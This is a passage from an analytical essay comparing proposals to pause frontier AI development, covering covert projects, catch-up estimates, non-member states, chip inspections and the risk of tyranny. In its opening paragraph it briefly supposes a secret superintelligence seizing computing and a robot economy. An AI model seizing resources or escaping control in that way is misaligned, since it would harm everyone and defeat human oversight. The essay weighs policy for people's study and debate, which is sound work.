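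The proposer answered that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use, and a covert project would have nowhere to buy replacements. If that is right, a project with 100,000 chips could not run for decades without a large secret store of spares. The proposer also thinks there is an over 70 percent chance that spies would discover the project, and that countries that had blown up their own factories would then bomb it. A secret superintelligence would also have little to take over in a world without large data centres or robot factories. Under Plan A, it might seize a few percent of an enormous stock of computing, along with a robot economy.

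Much therefore depends on how long a shutdown would hold and what people would do with the time. Supporters of Plan S hope for friendlier relations between the great powers, or for ways to make people more intelligent, before anyone tries again. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks Plan A might still produce evidence alarming enough to make governments switch to Plan S, but by then they would have far more chips to destroy.

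## How global and how intrusive would the controls have to be?

The critics' last premise is that a pause needs controls that amount to global government of computing. This premise makes two claims, one about how many states the controls must cover and one about how far they must reach into what people do with computers. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a worldwide pause might affect only a few dozen companies, and a single government could watch everyone in its own country.

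### If only one or two countries stop

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Both estimates are based on 2025 data and are for the time others would need to reach the point where the leaders stopped. Nobody knows how far that point is from superintelligence.

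Finke similarly puts the American lead at seven months on average since 2023. In July 2026 Scott Alexander estimated in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that open models, which anyone can download and most of which are Chinese, would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in another 6 to 12 months if trends held. This gap between open and closed models measures the gap between countries only indirectly, because a Chinese company could have a better model that it keeps closed.

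A pause by the United States alone would therefore last about six or seven months before a Chinese company drew level, or somewhat longer if Chinese developers slowed down once they had less to copy. Belrose predicted in 2023 that progress in countries outside a pause would set a deadline for ending it, and that governments under this pressure would struggle to lift it gradually. After six months without frontier training, the stored-up jump is small:

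2.5^(1/2) × 3^(1/2) ≈ 2.7

That is four or five months of ordinary progress. A two-year pause by the United States and China could leave the full 56-fold jump, and the two governments would have no time left for a slow exit, which would take further years. To end the pause safely, they would have to hold other countries back for perhaps four or five years instead of two.

### States that stay outside

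In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team argued that an agreement doesn't need to include every country if its members control the chips. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, no outsider could make state-of-the-art AI hardware, and the chips outsiders already owned would gradually break down or become obsolete. Members would also check that nobody abroad rented their computing power for banned work. Countries that already have very large numbers of chips would have to join, but most of them depend heavily on trade with the United States or China.

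The catch-up estimates for a covert project also apply to a state outside the agreement, though that state wouldn't have to hide. With a thirtieth of a leading laboratory's chips, it would need about three years to catch up if it could use everyone's methods, and about 12 years if it had to develop them alone. The team's proposals would push outsiders toward the longer time. People from member states would be forbidden to fund, teach or work for a banned project anywhere, and those who moved abroad to do so would risk arrest. Governments would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

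Countries that stay out could cause problems even without building superintelligence. Members would have to pay to monitor them, which might discourage small countries from joining. Outside companies could undercut competitors that pay to comply, and a member could secretly move its own banned research to a country without inspectors. The team proposes offering newcomers access to members' supervised computing and help with costs. States that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services, then sanctions. If one of them still moved toward superintelligence, members could use cyberattacks and finally seize or disable its hardware.

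The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world handles states that seek dangerous technology, but neither example is reassuring. North Korea built nuclear weapons and endured the sanctions, and other countries have repeatedly sabotaged Iran's programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and North Korea left. Four exceptions may be tolerable for nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues think one superintelligence would be as dangerous as a nuclear war. Chips give the members more leverage than uranium does, because a determined state can enrich its own uranium but can't soon build its own advanced chip industry.

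Nearly every government would therefore have to obey the controls, though only a few would have to agree to them. Matthew Barnett warned that forcing unwilling nations into a pause might require war. The MIRI team's graduated steps are meant to make war less likely, but the last is to attack another country's data centres.

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would run the council, each with a veto and its own inspectors. This isn't a world government in the usual sense, but most other countries would live under rules made by two powers. Taiwan could take part without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose inspectors it admits under a separate arrangement. If delay seemed dangerous, the director of the technical body could immediately tighten the limits on training, clusters or research, and the change would stand for 30 days before the council had to approve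 it.

Countries that refused to join would also lose free access to ordinary chips. Members could sell them advanced chips, even those unsuited to AI, only with permission and tracking. "Advanced" here means made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes the main processor in almost any recent phone or laptop. Members could still trade ordinary chips freely among themselves. If officials applied the rule to finished devices, people in non-member countries would be the first to have their everyday computers controlled.

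### The fear of permanent tyranny

Belrose thinks that a worldwide pause is unlikely, and that one would do more harm than good because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny. To show what enforcement might look like, Barnett borrows a scene from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings, and officers step in when it finds something suspicious. Bostrom was imagining a world where cheap technology lets almost anyone cause a catastrophe, and Barnett expects AI to become that kind of technology as training gets cheaper.

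Barnett also expects the damage to outlast the pause, and notes that people in the former East Germany still vote for socialist politicians much more often than people in the west. This is evidence that political attitudes can outlive a regime, but the East German police state itself collapsed. Barnett thinks a clearly imminent AI catastrophe would justify harsh controls, but that the evidence for one in 2023 was too weak.

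Quintin Pope, another participant in the 2023 debate, argued that a tyranny equipped with AI might last because rulers have so far been limited by how many people they can get to watch and control everyone else. AI systems are easy to copy, have no right to refuse, and do more or less what their developers train them to do. Pope thought GPT-4 was already capable enough to find dissent in a whole country's messages, and that the main obstacles were collecting the messages and building the computers to process them. A pause would leave this danger in place, because governments would keep the AI that already exists.

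Pope doesn't think all regulation concentrates power. A pause that stopped every leading laboratory equally would let smaller ones catch up, and slower hardware progress would probably reduce the advantage of rich organisations. Pope sees the danger in an official panel with broad discretion over who may use AI and for what. Political factions would fight to control the panel, and its members would have a reason never to admit that AI had become safe. Pope would limit officials to narrow safety questions and the most objective measurements available.

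A training cap does well by this standard, since officials would mostly count operations. The MIRI draft starts from such counts but adds a list of approved methods, exemptions for activities the director considers safe, and a research ban whose limits officials would have to judge. Plan A would have a consortium decide which published methods are too dangerous to use. These parts of the two plans require the kind of judgement Pope wants to keep away from officials.

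### Can inspectors separate risky computing from the rest?

Another critic, who advised the US government on chip export controls, argues that AI chips are harder to control without intrusion than uranium, to which supporters of a pause often compare them. Inspectors can track uranium without watching the households that use nuclear electricity, because uranium has only two main uses, while AI chips have a vast number. The critic spent months looking for a technique that would identify only the excessively risky uses of chips while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The critic supports some export controls and customer checks, but thinks severe control of chips would intrude on all people and industries.

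How intrusive the controls must be depends on what inspectors need to detect. If the law limits only the size of training runs, inspectors can look for the fast connections that training needs, and check electricity use and network traffic, without knowing what anyone's model is for.

The MIRI draft might still go further, because it would let inspectors ask operators to declare what their chips are doing and rerun some of the jobs to check. Rerunning a job requires the customer's data, or at least a protected copy of it. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to see only what they need, but they think that monitoring devices secure enough to replace on-site inspectors probably need another two to five years of development.

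The critic's objection is strongest for inference. One person might ask a model to speed up weather-forecasting code, and another might ask it to speed up nearly identical code for a banned training method. Somebody would have to examine the requests to tell them apart. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want a halt before AI can automate AI research. Such a halt may come too late for part of that research, since the best models already design some AI experiments more efficiently than human experts.

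### Medicines, meat and chips

Scott Alexander thinks critics are wrong to call Plan A's chip rules a surveillance state. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, data centres would have to register, accept inspections and have strong protection against cyberattacks. Any that trained AI would also have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed to run. Eventually, either the United States or China could halt the chips remotely.

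Alexander uses the comparison with addictive medicines to show how little such rules disturb everyone else. The medicine rules frustrate doctors and patients with forms and occasional shortages, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs $14. Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls 30 percent a year. The chip industry would go from roughly average among American industries to more heavily regulated than 95 percent of them. Alexander's estimate was 75 percent, but estimates from a chip expert and an AI model were higher.

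The comparison fits the plan's paperwork but leaves out its most unusual part, which is that foreign governments could switch off American AI computing, as they cannot do with American pharmacies. Drug law also includes the ban on cocaine, which, as Alexander acknowledges, led to unannounced police raids and street searches. How intrusive chip rules would be depends on how many people could break them. Only a few large companies can make AI chips or run big data centres, so rules for them would probably resemble those for Xanax. A ban on something that millions of people could do at home would be more like the ban on cocaine.

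There are also precedents for permanently inspecting facilities without inspecting the people who use what they produce. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate without government inspectors on site. Worldwide, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras.

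### What the January 2026 export rule requires

Alexander also argues that the United States already has many of the controls that people find frightening in Plan A, and that it adopted them in January 2026 with hardly any protest. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), is narrower than Alexander's list suggests. It covers exports to China and Macau of chips with up to about 1.3 times the processing power of an H100, such as Nvidia's H200. It also loosened the previous policy. Officials used to refuse licences for these chips by default, and now they consider each application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions.

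Besides customer checks, secure sites and laboratory tests, for which a sample of each shipment is enough, the rule sets three less familiar conditions:

- The exporter must show that American customers won't face delays, and that sales to China and Macau stay within half of American sales.
- The exporter must name remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places.
- A cloud company that receives the chips must promise not to pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.

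The Bureau expects about 100 more licence applications a year and about 28 extra hours of paperwork in total, not counting the cost of security or testing.

The rule supports Alexander's claim that a government can check a chipmaker's customers, and even their customers, without a police state. It is weaker evidence about a pause, because it doesn't apply to an American company buying chips for its own data centre in the United States. The incentives would also be different in a pause. Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for the rule, said that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Exporters accept the conditions because they gain access to a market, whereas companies in a pause would face similar checks and in many cases sell less.

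### Would racing concentrate power even more?

Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that gathers chips in known places and tracks researchers, but they argue that racing carries a greater risk of tyranny. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with very little public oversight. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, also warns that the concentration of power could be the "default path", because more intelligent AI has required more chips, data and electricity, and only a few organisations may be able to afford it.

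Pope also expects AI to favour large organisations, so the two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Much of their disagreement is about how near and likely the danger from AI is. To someone who expects superintelligence within a few years, a chip register is a small risk compared with a company that nobody can challenge. The register looks worse to someone who finds the evidence for an AI catastrophe weak, as Barnett did in 2023, because it creates a definite new power to prevent a speculative danger.

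Scher and colleagues use a 10 percent chance of extinction as an example of an unacceptable risk. If a pause would halve that chance, and permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, the pause is worthwhile as long as it adds less than five percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny. It could add more and still be worthwhile if racing also carries a substantial risk of tyranny, because the pause would prevent some of that. The critic who advised on export controls thinks a pause would probably add more risk than it removes, and that permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction. Nobody has a reliable estimate of any of these quantities.

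Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control shared between countries as safeguards. Shared control should make it hard for the United States or China to use the system to build its own superintelligence, because the other would be inspecting its data centres. It would do much less to protect citizens from their own government, because neither country would have much reason to object if the other used the research ban to silence people it disliked.

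Plan A tries to spread power more widely, and predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing. Alexander is less confident, because a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power without the parts that spread it.

### What each design would take from people

| Design | AI and chip companies | Researchers and small firms | Everyone else |
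|---|---|---|---|
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | Auditors check how they use their newest models | Little change | Better models arrive some months later |
| A training cap | They must report large training runs and keep below the limit | Little change, unless the cap is very low | AI improves more slowly |
| A halt to new AI chips | Inspectors visit factories, and chipmakers lose their best-selling products | Computing becomes scarce | AI services probably cost more |
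| Plan A | Inspections, compulsory publication and remote off switches | No new open-weight models | Possibly a tax on consumer chips, or a redesign |
| The MIRI draft | Inspectors on site, who must approve many training runs | Research bans, interviews and registration of small clusters | General-purpose AI largely stops improving |
| Plan S with chip production dismantled | They lose factories and many of their chips | Probably research bans | A severe stock market crash, and probably dearer electronics |

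Plan A would restrict individual freedom most clearly by banning the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download, after 2030. Nobody would search people's computers for older ones. Alexander calls the ban a real loss but suspects that such models may disappear anyway. Recent ones cost over $100 million to train, and companies may not give away models that cost $10 billion. Governments also worry that people will use open-weight models for hacking, since a developer can't enforce safeguards on a model after releasing it. Plan A would instead make companies publish their research, so that any company with similar computing could build a comparable model. That would help rival companies and smaller countries, but not a person who wants to run a private model at home.

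The consumer chip measures would come later, if at all. Alexander expects people would pay a tax at most and would never need a licence for a laptop.

The MIRI draft would require much more of small organisations. A university with more than 16 H100s might have to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update their registers of chips every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval, and broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed. A country might have to accept up to 20 surprise inspections a year. It would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and until then officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site.

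The controls would restrict researchers the most. Besides the interviews and job monitoring, Scher and colleagues at MIRI want governments to discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to rogue states. They say penalties may need to be severe, and suggest in a footnote that governments could explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude harmless programs such as spellcheckers.

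### Where the critics' description becomes accurate

On the first three rungs of the ladder, governments cap training runs, limit new chips and track large clusters. This is heavy industrial regulation with foreign inspectors. It would be expensive for companies and would need unusual trust between rival states, but it wouldn't require anyone to watch ordinary computer users, so "global government of computing" describes it poorly. The phrase fits better as the threshold for inspection falls from clusters of 10,000 chips to clusters of 16, because inspectors then have to deal with universities and small firms in every member state.

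The description becomes partly accurate on the fourth rung, where governments restrict research and data. They would decide what AI researchers may study, teach and publish, which would directly affect perhaps tens of thousands of people. Most other people would notice little, but Barnett would be right that the controls would restrict what people now regard as free speech.

*Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a newsletter essay by a critic of AI regulation, puts the boundary in nearly the same place. It accepts a neutral cap on hardware as the best compromise in theory, because a numerical limit can treat all companies alike. Limits on research, it argues, mean telling people that the government will arrest them for publishing papers or code. The essay also warns that a state which insists on knowing everything about an industry will end up controlling it. The MIRI draft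 partly supports that warning, because the system that tracks chips would also let the council cap their production, and officials could lower the 16-chip limit to eight.

The fifth rung, limits on consumer devices, would affect everyone, as the critics say. How soon a pause would need these limits depends on how fast research advances. If methods improve threefold a year, a single PC could have enough computing power to train a dangerous model after about 12 years. A pause of two to five years can stay well below this rung, but one meant to last for decades can avoid it only if research slows a great deal.

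Controlling inference could bring ordinary people under supervision much sooner. If AI systems can do banned research, a government that wants to stop it has to know what people ask those systems to do, even if it doesn't control personal computers. Some of this monitoring already exists. Alexander recounts that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. Companies now decide what to look for and when to report it, but under a treaty that covered inference, governments would make those decisions for everyone who uses AI.
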